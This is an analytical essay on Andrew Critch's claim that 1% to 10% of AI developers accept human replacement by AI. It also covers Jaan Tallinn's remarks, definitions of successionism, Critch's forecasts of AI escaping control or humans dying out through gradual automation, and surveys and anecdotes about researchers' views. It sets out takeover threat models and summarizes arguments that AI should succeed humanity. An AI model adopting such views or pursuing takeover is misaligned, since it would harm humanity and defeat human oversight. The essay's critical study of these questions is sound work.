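# Andrew Critch's and Jaan Tallinn's reports that people who build AI accept human replacement

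## What Critch and Tallinn said, and when

In October 2024, Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher, wrote that many colleagues in his field had told him humanity should be replaced by AI. He estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. People sometimes credit Jaan Tallinn, an investor in AI companies and Critch's business partner, with similar remarks, but much less of what Tallinn said on the subject is on record.

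Critch says that some people foresee AI leading to human extinction within our lifetimes and accept it, an attitude he calls successionism. Most warnings about AI and human extinction instead describe an accident, in which engineers build a system they cannot control and it kills everyone. Critch's evidence is private conversation, so it matters whom he and Tallinn were in a position to talk to.

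### The two men and their access

Critch earned his doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, where he applied algebraic geometry to machine learning models, and later worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital. He dates his worry about AI to 2010. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) ("x-safety" is short for existential safety), he recalls that the machine learning professor Andrew Ng came to Berkeley that year and convinced him that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in their lifetimes. Ng later became known for comparing fear of AGI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. AGI means AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

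Critch then made a career of working on the problem. In 2015 and 2016 he did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how people could keep control of AI more capable than themselves. He was the first full-time employee of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He also founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academic work on threats to human survival, and cofounded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants in the same area.

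By October 2024, Critch had spent about nine years among AI researchers in these positions, first as a colleague and later also helping to distribute funding. Nearly all of the positions are in universities and nonprofits, so he knows the industry closely but from outside. His 2024 post explains why he does not work full-time with the big AI labs, and does not mention his having been on the staff of one.

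Tallinn is closer to the top of the AI industry than Critch. An Estonian programmer and founding engineer of Skype, he invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, and in 2021 he led the first large funding round of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He has also spent heavily on AI safety and provides much of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes. An early investor deals with founders and directors, whom Critch might meet only occasionally.

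Critch and Tallinn are also business partners. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the post that contains the estimate, Critch names Tallinn and Nick Hay as his cofounders at HealthcareAgents.com, a start-up that uses AI for patient advocacy and diagnosis. He says both have thought for well over a decade about what AI could do to humanity. So if Tallinn did say the same things as Critch, the agreement would be between two people who have had many opportunities to discuss the subject.

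### Critch in May 2023

Critch wrote about how AI might end humanity well before he wrote about people who accept that outcome. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, an earlier essay on the forum LessWrong, he drew a diagram of the smallest set of industries that could run without human workers or customers. A "multipolar" world has many powerful AI systems and many owners, none of them in charge of the whole.

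That is still the main danger in the May 2023 priorities post. Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%, and below 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI. He expected AGI within ten years, and expected most people to live through its arrival. He gave a probability of about 50% to a slower scenario in which humanity gradually loses control of how the global economy works, then dies out from some mixture of pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict. He put the chance of a single AI system escaping human control at 15% to 25%, and said he had raised it from 10% to 15% after watching how Microsoft behaved.

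Nobody in this scenario has to want the outcome. Critch stressed that it could happen even if each AI system is "safe" in the narrow sense of obeying its creators and users, because the problem comes from how the systems and their owners interact.

Much of the rest concerns how to treat the people who build AI, toward whom Critch was more generous than many of his readers. He called himself, on balance, a fan of OpenAI. He argued that by releasing useful but visibly fallible products, the company had let the public come to understand AI and, in time, its risks. He found OpenAI's conduct consistent with its public statements, and he liked the charter in which it made commitments to its staff and the public. He thought the world was vilifying OpenAI too much. In his view, critics were attacking it because its openness made it an easy target, and other companies would learn from this to say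 less.

Critch wanted federal sanctions against Microsoft, then OpenAI's main partner, for what he called "reckless deployment of AI models", and he wanted it banned from training large models at all. He wrote nothing harsher about any company that month, but he accused Microsoft of carelessness and did not accuse anyone there of being content to see humanity die.

Critch also thought that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had once seemed thoughtful on the subject, and he blamed LeCun's later, weaker arguments partly on the rudeness of AI safety advocates. He feared that the public would also treat Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic badly, with the same result. He wrote that if readers remembered one thing, it should be "Please try to be nice to people you disagree with".

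The post doesn't mention developers who accept extinction, which is a little surprising given how much of it is about the character and conduct of people in the industry. Critch may not yet have heard such views, or not often enough to think them important. Or he may have heard them and kept quiet, because mentioning colleagues who would let humanity die would have ruined a plea against vilification. He has given no dates for the conversations he later described, so choosing between these explanations is guesswork. His forecast of a slow economic extinction did not originally depend on the claim about attitudes, since he had already made it, at about the same probability, without mentioning any such people.

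In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked Critch for a story of how humanity might avoid the outcome. Critch replied that he did not have one. He offered a guess about worldwide limits on computing power, but said it was not an optimistic guess.

### The October 2024 estimate

By the autumn of 2024, Critch planned to build up industries that serve people, health care above all, and he explained why in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He addressed the post mainly to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a great deal of money and effort into AI safety. He thought its members had come to take sudden loss of control seriously but were neglecting what happens to human industries afterwards. He now put the chance that humanity does not survive the development of AI at around 85%, with the larger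 part still coming from the slow economic route.

Critch now described this slow process as "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans", which he had not said in 2023. He wrote that he anticipated it partly because he had met "a surprising number of people" who seemed okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Based on talking to "hundreds of colleagues in the field", he thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and "maybe as high as 10%", feel this way. He added that many of these colleagues had "graciously conveyed" to him that humanity probably does not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

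Critch is fairly confident that more than 1% of AI developers accept human replacement, but he says only that the share is "maybe" as high as 10%.

Critch's percentages also describe a milder attitude than the one his colleagues voiced, which was a judgement that humanity does not deserve to survive. "Okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals" could describe someone who would rather humanity survived but cares more about something else. Critch mentions both attitudes in a single sentence, and for the harsher one he gives no figure, only the word "many".

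A little earlier in the post, Critch gives a similar range for a different group. He expects that 1% to 10% of *humans* will gradually and willfully come to tolerate an economy that no longer serves people, and will gain power from it until they too are dead. This is a forecast about humans in general, while his estimate for AI developers is about how many hold the attitude already. Quoting "1 to 10%" from the post is therefore ambiguous without naming the group.

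Elsewhere Critch writes that he has met people who think humanity is worth sacrificing for a transhumanist future, in which technology carries life beyond the human form. He has met others who see AI systems as humanity's children and our replacement as a normal change of generations. He believes he has also seen romantic relationships with AI reinforce a bias against humanity. He does not say how many of these people build AI for a living.

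He gives no names, employers or job titles, and he does not describe how the subject came up or what question, if any, he asked. He also does not define "AI developer", which is his own phrase. It might cover a professor or a graduate student as easily as an engineer at OpenAI, and "colleagues in the field" is no narrower.

Critch also makes no separate estimate for the heads of AI companies, so his figures don't support a claim that one in ten of them is a successionist. The executives in his post are from other industries. He compares people who put their own or their tribe's goals above humanity to tobacco companies, and short-sighted people to oil executives who do nothing about global warming. These comparisons illustrate how a person might drift into accepting extinction, and do not report what any AI company's chief executive told him.

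Critch disagrees with these people, and calls giving up humanity for a transhumanist future "unnecessarily disloyal to humanity". But the word "graciously" suggests that he appreciated their candour, and he keeps their names private. The year before, he had asked everyone to be nicer to their opponents, so people may well tell him things they don't tell others.

Critch continued to defend the forecast in public, including for more than two and a half hours on Liron Shapira's podcast on 16 November 2024, in Doom Debates' *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024). The episode's description gave his 85% figure and presented the disagreement as one about speed. In that account, Critch expects humanity to get past the danger of a self-improving superintelligence and then die out through what he calls industrial dehumanization, the gradual automation of industry until the economy neither needs nor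 serves people.

### Tallinn and the United Nations talk

In the October 2024 post, just after the estimate and his account of what his colleagues told him, Critch writes that the replacement of humanity would involve "a major rebalancing of global industries", in which a machine economy flourishes and a human economy languishes. The machine economy he describes consists of the industries needed to make and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, including health care, agriculture, education and entertainment. He then writes that his cofounder Jaan Tallinn "recently spoke about this at a United Nations gathering in New ...".

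In context, "this" refers to the rebalancing of industries. Because the sentence comes right after the one about developers, a quick reader could think that Tallinn had told the United Nations about successionists in the AI industry. Critch does not quote the talk, name the meeting, or say that Tallinn brought up anyone's private views. He presents the 1% to 10% as his own impression from his conversations.

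Even if every AI developer would be horrified by human extinction, companies might still automate one industry after another because their competitors were doing so, and the economy could end up with little use for people. Critch made this argument himself in 2023. A speaker can give the same warning without holding any opinion about what developers think. The New York talk, as Critch describes it, therefore shows that Tallinn shares Critch's worry about the economy, but it does not corroborate Critch's account of the private conversations.

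Tallinn's reports therefore provide much less evidence of insiders' attitudes than Critch's do. Tallinn's investments make him better placed than Critch to know what founders and directors say among themselves, so a dated, first-hand account from him of people at that level who accept extinction would be important evidence. His New York talk does not provide one. Of the two men, only Critch gives a figure in support of the claim that people who build AI accept human replacement.

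## What Critch means by accepting replacement, and what he infers from it

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch adopts the word successionism "for lack of a better term". A successionist both expects human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts it. Accepting that AI will amount to one or more new species does not by itself make someone a successionist.

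Other writers now use "successionist" differently. Émile Torres's *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) quotes the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, who defines successionists as people who think that AI is our rightful heir and that we should hand the world over to it, even if we go extinct. Her definition describes people who have a moral theory and want a particular outcome, whereas many of the people Critch calls successionists have no such theory and simply don't mind if AI replaces humanity.

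### Six attitudes

Critch lists six attitudes that can lead to successionism. An egoist who expects to die someday may care more about personal goals than about what happens to humanity, and a tribalist may feel the same about the goals of a group. Critch thinks arms dealers who stoke conflicts for money are a bit like this. A shortsighted person is fixated on some near-term goal at the expense of humanity's survival afterwards. All three are indifferent to whether humanity survives, and a future with people in it would presumably suit them just as well.

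Misanthropes do want humanity to die. They think people are harmful or evil, and may want to punish them for what they have done to the environment, past cultures or other species. Critch replies that destroying everyone is far too great a punishment.

People with the other three attitudes Critch describes endorse a future that they believe requires sacrificing humanity's existence. Some transhumanists would give humanity up for the future they hope for. A person in love with an AI system may come to see something beautiful in dying for it, or in everyone doing so. Critch calls artificial romance one of the fastest growing uses of AI and suspects that many people will find this idea appealing. Some who think of AI systems as humanity's children accept that the children will replace us, though Critch notes that others make the same comparison without accepting replacement. He answers that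 the sacrifice is unnecessary because people can develop AI without giving up humanity.

One reader of the post suggested that successionism could also arise among people who come to believe, for decent reasons, that AI systems deserve moral concern, and who might then put AI's interests first.

Shortsightedness fits the definition badly, because someone who never thinks beyond the next few years has not foreseen human extinction, let alone accepted it. Critch says only that the attitudes *can lead to* successionism, so he does not contradict himself, but it is hard to tell whom he would count as a successionist.

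Critch groups these different people together because they can work together. He writes that successionist developers can pursue the same project without saying which kind they are, and can cover for one another in temporary alliances. He seems right about the danger, but the differences still matter for preventing it, because a fine or a better offer might change an egoist's behaviour but probably not a misanthrope's.

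### Hard cases

Critch puts the probability of human extinction at 85%, but he is not a successionist, because he asks his readers to help change the forecast. It is harder to classify someone who expects a bad outcome and is also building the technology. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big labs. He expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome", he told her, but he saw no way to stop superintelligence, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die. He is not a successionist either, since he expects people to survive without power and would rather they kept it.

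If he had said the same about extinction, he would foresee it, regret it and still help bring it about. "Accepting" an outcome can mean approving of it or just no longer resisting it, and Critch does not specify which he means. He writes that AI developers feel "okay with causing human extinction", which sounds stronger than resignation. If accepting does mean more than resignation, a builder who regrets extinction is not a successionist, though a listener could easily take him for one in a private conversation.

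A person who welcomes AI descendants and wants them to live beside people is not a successionist in Critch's sense. Torres doubts that such coexistence could last, because biological humans would be useless in a world run by far more capable beings and would use up resources that those beings could put to other purposes. Torres argues that humans would therefore soon die out. If Torres is right, people who hope for coexistence are working toward an extinction that they haven't accepted, because they don't foresee it. Torres's larger complaint is that talk of AI successionism hides another group in Silicon Valley, who want to become digital beings themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. This group overlaps with Critch's sacrificial transhumanists only where its members see that biological humanity would die out and accept it.

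Only the limit to our lifetimes keeps Critch's definition from covering someone who would accept a peaceful handover over several centuries. *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of views on the subject, treats the timing of an extinction, how the last generations live and die, and the kind of successor they leave as important in their own right. So the limit is not necessarily arbitrary, even though someone who accepts a slow handover and a successionist might want the same final state. If people slowly had fewer children, or altered their bodies until biologists no longer called them *Homo sapiens*, the species could end without anyone dying early. Critch forecasts that everyone will be dead by 2050, which would cut short the lives of most people now living.

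In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander sets conditions for accepting AI successors. He writes that it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever, and he is not sure that every machine capable of outcompeting us would be conscious. He would be more willing to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals than something like a hive mind, and he hopes they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any AI would study physics, because physics is useful for almost any goal, but he suspects that music is a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and that an AI optimized for one goal might have no music.

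Even if AI met all these conditions, Alexander would object to a takeover by force. He imagines a fleet of aliens coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own, but he thinks we should still fight them because people have basic rights to life, liberty and property.

In Alexander's optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they come to prefer robot lovers to human ones. He can therefore imagine a human extinction he would not call a catastrophe. But he does not foresee one. He writes that the kind of AI he would be comfortable ceding the future to will not appear by default, so he does not meet Critch's definition of a successionist. Critch does not say how he classified colleagues who attached similar conditions,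 and his count of successionists could depend considerably on that choice.

Teslo reads a more recent essay by Alexander as favouring a world in which people let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once they are convinced it is fully aligned. People survive in that world, and Teslo distinguishes this view, which she calls handover, from the view that human extinction would be welcome.

### Why anyone would defend succession

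David Shapiro (2026) once believed in replacement and now rejects it, but he thinks the arguments for it deserve a hearing. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, he follows the physicist Max Tegmark in dividing life into three stages. Genes more or less dictate what trees and insects do, humans can also learn and pass on knowledge, and machines could redesign their own hardware as well. Shapiro argues that unless people have souls or some other special endowment, there is no scientific reason they must always be superior to machines. This is a good reason to expect that machines could surpass us, but not yet a reason to want us gone, because a more capable being can live alongside a less capable one.

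A defender of replacement needs a moral premise. According to Samuel, successionists hold that AIs could become our moral superiors, which would make it wrong to keep them subordinate. Another argument is utilitarian and counts every being's welfare equally. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilization, but AI systems that outlived us might carry it on and lead good lives, so on this view insisting on a human future favours our own species. This argument depends on AI systems having experiences that matter morally. Even if they do, it would still be terrible to kill the people alive now.

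Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, argue from evolution and physics. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, they want as much intelligence in the universe as possible, have no preference for human minds, and expect conscious intelligence to outcompete the unconscious kind. The survey finds that the physics is not enough to support all these claims, and points out that AI systems might waste their resources fighting one another. It also makes a simpler argument for delay. Extinction is irreversible, so even someone who thinks AI would make better use of the universe can wait until people know more about what would replace them.

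Others don't rely on a moral premise and simply treat replacement as unavoidable. Jan Kulveit describes this as one of the ways of coming to terms with replacement in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*.

### From the attitude to the forecast

Critch's forecast starts with AGI arriving soon. In October 2024, he gave a 20% chance that developers would build it in 2025 and an 80% chance that they would build it by the end of 2029.

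He then estimated about a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first few AGI systems and die out as a result. He placed 28 of those percentage points before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. He gave a further 50% to extinction through industrial dehumanization, which left 15% for survival. He placed 40 of those 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

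The 50% falls entirely within the 65% of futures in which humanity avoids losing control. So Critch thinks that even if people keep control of the first AGI systems, which is the problem most AI safety researchers work on, they have about a 77% chance (50 in 65) of dying out afterwards.

In these futures, AI systems become obedient and capable enough to do any human job on request. The machine economy keeps growing without human workers or customers, while the human economy languishes and people eventually die out.

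Competition could explain much of the automation, but it is less clear why people would let the process continue until it killed them. Critch answers that he expects 1% to 10% of humans to tolerate the process and gain power from it. Such a minority could prevail if owners who put no limits on automation kept growing faster than owners who did. Critch does not show how he gets from a minority of that size to a probability of 50%.

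Critch cites what he has heard from AI developers as one reason for expecting this trend. But 1% to 10% of humanity is about 80 million to 800 million people, nearly all of whom have never built an AI system, and we can infer little about their attitudes from those of a few hundred of his colleagues. Developers and owners of AI might still have enough power to drive the process without tens of millions of sympathizers, so the danger could be real even if his forecast about humanity in general is wrong.

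### Why obedient AI is not enough

Much technical work on AI safety aims to make AI systems do what people want. Critch welcomes this work because it reduces the risk of losing control of AI. But he does not think it helps with industrial dehumanization, where AI systems may perfectly obey successionists who care little about humanity and perhaps not much about their own survival. For example, a mining company's AI could follow its owner's every instruction while the company poisoned a city's water supply.

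Obedience may even make this path easier, since owners can hardly automate whole industries with machines that ignore instructions. Critch doesn't make that claim, but he is dismayed that people give so little attention to how to run the economy once AI is obedient enough to do all human work.

Critch wants humanity to act as a special interest group. In ordinary regulatory capture, an industry gains control over its regulators. Critch hopes that industries serving people will gain similar influence and use it to favour humans over machines. These industries would have a commercial interest in keeping their customers alive, and would lobby for laws that require human involvement in industry. He also supports such laws directly, along with social movements that celebrate humanity, but he thinks the effective altruism community has neglected business. He argues that ChatGPT did far more than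 all the earlier reports and arguments to make policymakers take AGI seriously, because people could use it themselves.

Critch prefers health care to the other human industries for three reasons. It extends and improves people's lives whatever happens later. It forces developers to work out how AI can look after people while respecting their autonomy and consent, which he considers a central problem of alignment. It is also unlikely to alarm a rival country. He expects that the United States would not be too worried if China developed much better health care, whereas better AI for education or entertainment could look like a propaganda weapon.

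His company plays a modest part in this. Critch told a reader that it collects a patient's medical records, researches health questions and helps the patient prepare for doctors' appointments. Its success would help patients, but it is unclear whether companies like it could ever influence the economy as a whole.

### Objections to the forecast

In the comments on the post, a reader called RobertM asked whether loss of control makes the slow route, industrial dehumanization, redundant. He argued that technology powerful enough for AI to escape and kill everyone would also let people kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose, even if they had solved the control problem. The slow route would then never have time to finish.

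Critch replied that his categories do not overlap. If humanity loses control and then dies out through industrial dehumanization, he counts that under the 35%, and the 50% covers only cases without any loss of control. He agreed that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the most likely cause, but his slow route runs until 2050. This explains how the percentages fit together but does not fully answer RobertM, who also worried that people might use AI they still controlled to kill everyone quickly. Critch's percentages add up to 100 and include no separate figure for that. He lists armed conflict among the ways the slow process could kill people, but a sudden war fought with weapons that people still controlled would hardly count as gradual automation of industry.

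RobertM also asked how people could keep protecting human industries if they had no economic, political or military power. Critch conceded that they couldn't. He wrote that humans must, "almost by definition", keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He thinks they still have some in health care, because they are its final customers, and he wants to preserve it. But customers have influence only while they have money to spend. If nobody needs human labour, people's income will have to come from property or the state, and a thriving medical industry does not by itself secure either. Another reader argued that machines can multiply so much faster than people that any industry devoted to humans would soon be too small to matter.

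Another objection concerns the role Critch gives successionists. A commenter pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The commenter thought the harder problem would be getting these people to agree that extinction was coming and on which policies would prevent it, and suggested that AI could help with both. If the process took many years, there would be time to use that help.

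This is a serious problem for a forecast that relies on 1% to 10% of humanity. Critch can answer that this minority gains power as automation proceeds, so by the time everyone else agrees on the danger, they may no longer be able to stop it. But this answer depends as much on the majority being slow to recognize the danger as on the minority accepting it.

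## How much the evidence can show

Critch estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, accept human replacement. He bases this on his memory of conversations with colleagues. He has published no list or count of those conversations, and he hasn't named the colleagues, so nobody else can ask them what they meant.

Such testimony can be good evidence that a view exists. Critch was well placed to hear it, and although the estimate supports his own forecast, he has no obvious reason to make the conversations up. But estimating how common the view is requires counting everyone he talked to, including the people who said nothing memorable on the subject. A colleague who says that humanity should make way for machines is hard to forget, while Critch may well have forgotten dozens of conversations in which people took human survival for granted.

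His range is wide enough to allow for some of this. If "hundreds of colleagues" means about 300, 1% to 10% of them is 3 to 30 people. The lower end fits badly with his remark that "many" colleagues had told him humanity should give way to AI, since few people would call three "many".

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Critch talked with 300 AI developers and 10 of them (3.3%) told him that AI should replace humanity. If the 300 were a random sample of all AI developers, the 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in who was sampled, would run from roughly 2% to 6%. Ten such remarks would then be enough to support what he wrote.

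However, Critch met these people through his work, so they are probably not a representative sample of AI developers. If people who hold the view were twice as likely to talk with him as people who don't, a fair sample would have contained 5 of them for every 290 others, and the true share would be about 1.7%. An overestimate is plausible because Critch is known for his work on human extinction, and people with strong opinions about it have a reason to seek him out. The true share would be below 1% only if people who hold the view were more than about 3.4 times as likely as others to talk with him.

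Selection effects can be larger than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the median attendee put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of power, between 40% and 60%. When AI researchers answered a very similar question in 2023, their median was 5%. The study attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to differences in wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

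Concealment would make Critch's count too low. If half of the people who hold the view hid it from him, the true number was 20 of the 300, or 6.7%. This is plausible too, since people may be reluctant to tell someone who works to prevent human extinction that they don't mind it. If both errors occurred, they would almost cancel out, and the true share would be 3.4%. Without knowing the size of either error, we can't say whether Critch's estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

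Critch could also have misunderstood people. Researchers like to argue for positions they don't hold, and some who joke about robot overlords don't mean it. When a view is rare, a few such mistakes matter a lot. If Critch misread just 2% of the colleagues who did not hold the view, about 6 of the 10 would be mistakes, and the true share would fall to about 1.4%.

The definition can matter more than any of this. Suppose that only 3 of the 10 expected extinction within our lifetimes, as Critch's definition of a successionist requires. Successionists would then make up 1% of the sample. Suppose also that another 30 colleagues told him they would regret extinction but had given up resisting it. Anyone who counts resignation as acceptance, and drops the time limit, would get 40 out of 300, or 13%. The same conversations could therefore give anything from 1% to 13%, depending on the definition,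 while sampling error alone gives 2% to 6%. Talking to 900 people instead of 300 would narrow the sampling error to between about 2.3% and 4.7%, but it would not settle which definition to use.

### What Tallinn could add

A second witness helps most when he has heard from different people than the first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful observer is four times as likely to report hearing this view often if it is common as if it is rare. Reports from two such observers with separate acquaintances would together favour the view being common by sixteen to one. If the second observer only repeats what the first told him, the ratio stays at four to one.

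Tallinn would fall somewhere in between. He and Critch run a company together and move in the same circles, so he may have heard about some of these people from Critch or met them himself. The New York talk, which by Critch's account was about the economy, adds nothing to the calculation.

### Public statements

Some well-known people have said similar things openly. Much of what circulates about them comes from David A. Price's 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay about people he calls "cheerful apocalyptics". Frank Landymore summarized the essay for the technology site Futurism in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

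Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told Price that there is nothing "sacred" about humankind. He compared making AI to having children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. If people were holding the universe back from being as good as it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. Landymore's headline does not describe this well, because Sutton was speaking on the record and accepted extinction only on a condition that he did not say was true. He also gave no date, so these remarks alone don't make him a successionist in Critch's sense.

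The evidence about Larry Page, the cofounder of Google, is more indirect. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Page was one of the most powerful people in the industry, so the story matters if it is accurate. But it is someone else's memory of an argument at a party, and it doesn't show what Page thought would happen to humans.

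Effective accelerationism is easier to document, because its supporters publish. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the movement in 2022 and has described it as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems. He has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not live in bodies like ours. Vox lists some powerful sympathizers. The investor Marc Andreessen named thinkers from the movement among his "patron saints". Sam Altman of OpenAI once posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put the movement's abbreviation in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company.

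Counting all of these men as accepting extinction would be a mistake. Altman's post reads like banter. A person can also adopt the movement's label because he wants fast growth and light regulation, without having thought much about Verdon's metaphysics.

These statements show that some influential people hold the view. They can't show how common it is, because AI is a large field. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) counted 165,226 people who wrote AI papers posted to one online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. A handful of famous people could hold the view whether it was shared by ten percent of that group (about 16,500 people), one percent (about 1,650) or far fewer.

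### What other people have heard in private

Several other people have described private conversations much like Critch's. In Price's essay, Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, said that some AI researchers feel ordinary people have a "reprehensible mind virus" that makes them favour humans over AI. He said that the number who believe this "is small", but that they hold very influential positions. Lanier also told Vox that he meets many people in AI who believe "it would be good to wipe out people", according to Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*.

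"Many" and "small" can both be right, because someone who knows thousands of people in technology could meet dozens who think this way even if they make up 1% of the field. Lanier gives no percentage, though, and he is not neutral. In *Will AI become God?* (2025), an interview on Vox's podcast The Gray Area, he argued that AI is not a new entity and is better understood as a form of collaboration between people. He may therefore describe his opponents' beliefs more harshly than they would.

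The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel reported something closer to what Critch describes. In September 2025, she attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told her that it was fine if humans did not survive, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so in some sense the human spirit would live on. "So on the cosmic level", he said, "I'm okay with it."

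This is the clearest piece of support for Critch. The speaker works at a major AI company, and he told a journalist he would accept the end of humanity, not just a loss of power. He gave no date for the extinction, so he might still fall outside Critch's definition. To attend, Samuel had to agree to name only the keynote speakers, which suggests that people with this view do hide it, at least from the public.

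The symposium is a poor guide to how common the view is. Brad Carson, a former congressman, said there that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. The organizer, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, told him that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If Faggella was right, people elsewhere mostly agree with Carson. Carson also came without wanting a successor, so we can't assume that the Anthropic or DeepMind staff who attended came because they wanted one. Samuel writes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Her reporting partly supports the claim about influence, but it doesn't show what share of AI developers agree.

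Even in that room, people disagreed about what they wanted. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and expected only a select group to make it through the transformation. Other guests were transhumanists who wanted some version of humanity to continue. A headcount of the guests would therefore have had the same problem of definition as Critch's estimate.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has gathered researchers' views more systematically. In an interview recorded for 80,000 Hours in June 2026, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi that she had spoken off the record with researchers at the leading AI labs, some of them friends and some strangers, for about an hour each. She asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all of them said they had no idea. Because she asked everyone the same question, she could report how common that answer was.

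Sun heard the remarks about human replacement in casual conversation, and she did not describe asking these researchers about it in the same way. At a conference workshop, a man told her that everyone else there was worried about what would happen to humans, while he worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be running the show. Another influential figure told her on a walk that he was more interested in what AI systems would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

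Both men sound indifferent to human control, but neither said that people should die out. Sun also does not think the attitude is common inside the labs. That is compatible with Critch's estimate, since few people would call a belief common if 1% or even 5% of their colleagues held it.

There may also be a reason for the view to be more common in the labs than elsewhere. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people feel more tension about the dangers of AI the closer they are to those building AGI, and that believing in a worthy successor is one way to relieve it, though a less common one than, for example, deciding that the risk is low. This is a psychological theory, unsupported by any count of people who hold the view. If it is right, the share who hold the view could be much higher among staff at leading labs than among AI researchers in general, and Critch's phrase "AI developers"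 could mean either group.

Together, these accounts make it hard to believe that Critch imagined the attitude or misheard everyone. Lanier, Samuel and Sun each describe their own conversations, but the speakers are anonymous, so the same person could appear in more than one account. None of the three gives a number, so their accounts don't help us choose between 1% and 10%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

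A survey could provide much better evidence, but no survey has turned up that asks AI researchers whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The best-known surveys ask how likely extinction is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers that 2,778 researchers gave in 2023. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

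These answers about the probability of extinction don't show whether researchers would accept it. Critch puts the probability at 85% and is trying to prevent extinction, while someone who puts it at 1% might not mind it. The researchers also rated how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, and the questionnaire gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" result. Even a successionist could agree that extinction would be extremely bad *for humans*, so these ratings don't show who is a successionist either.

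The 2023 survey is still a useful example of how to limit selection effects. Katja Grace, who leads it, explains in *FAQ* (2025) that her team wrote to every author it could reach from six leading publication venues, kept the topic out of the invitation and paid people to answer. About 15% responded. Her team also compared demographics and other details between the people who responded and many of those who didn't. Critch could do none of this because he hadn't planned his conversations as a survey.

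These precautions did not persuade everyone to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who fear extinction. If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate how worried the field is. Grace thinks this probably did not inflate the results much.

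In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues ran a larger survey that deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. They invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. They give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share of people who started the survey. About three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

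*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Ananya Karanam, gives the full results for the survey question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, and 1.4% of respondents said that nothing worried them. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

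The 3.4% are the respondents who fear extinction above everything else, so they are the least likely of all respondents to be successionists. The figure happens to fall inside Critch's range, but it isn't evidence for that range. The other 96.6% aren't thereby accepting the end of humanity, because someone who worries most about fake news may think that extinction is very unlikely. A successionist would presumably have given some answer other than extinction, perhaps that progress might stall, which was the main worry of 1%. But plenty of people who aren't successionists also want faster progress.

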